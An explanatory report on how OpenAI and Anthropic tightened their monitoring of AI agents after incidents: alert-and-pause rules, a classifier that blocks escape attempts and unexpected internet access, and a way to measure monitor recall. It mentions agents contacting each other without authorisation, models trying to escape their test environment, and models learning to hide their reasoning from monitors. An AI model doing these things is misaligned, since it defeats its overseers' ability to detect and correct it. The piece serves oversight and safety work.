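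### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced in August that it was extending its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing, and that it aimed to cover every run in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something worrying. The most severe alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If on-call staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

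The rule about pausing addresses the decision of 27 June most directly, because uncertain alerts no longer pass by default. It would not settle every such case, since the staff in June knew what the agents were doing but misjudged how serious it was. To address such misjudgements, OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised contact between agents, and deciding who may stop a run. Several of these measures were still plans when OpenAI published its report.

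Anthropic went further by adding a classifier to its internal tests that checks in real time whether a model is trying to escape its environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to run similar monitors. It is also making flags harder for reviewers to dismiss. Blocking prevents harm that a later alert can't, but a false positive now ruins a test run instead of only taking up a reviewer's time.

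Monitors of this kind work best while models reason openly. If a company trains a model to avoid setting off the monitor, the model may learn to conceal what it is doing, and alerts would fall even though the failures continued. For this reason, Anthropic modified the version of its classifier that it uses in training. It also disclosed that a fraction of its earlier training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised chains of thought. It tries to avoid doing so because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

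Outside reviews have mostly examined the incidents rather than these changes. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its main findings and help identify improvements, but METR's inquiry did not cover the remedies. As of 31 August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies, and Information Age reported on 1 December that the breach had strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. None of these accounts includes an outside measurement of how many failures the new monitors miss.

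Testers could measure this by planting known failures among ordinary runs without telling the people who operate the monitor. If the monitor caught 59 out of 59, its recall for failures of that kind would probably be above 95%, since a monitor with exactly 95% recall would have only a 4.8% chance of catching them all (0.95⁵⁹). The testers could also count how often staff stopped the run after an alert, the step that failed on 27 June.
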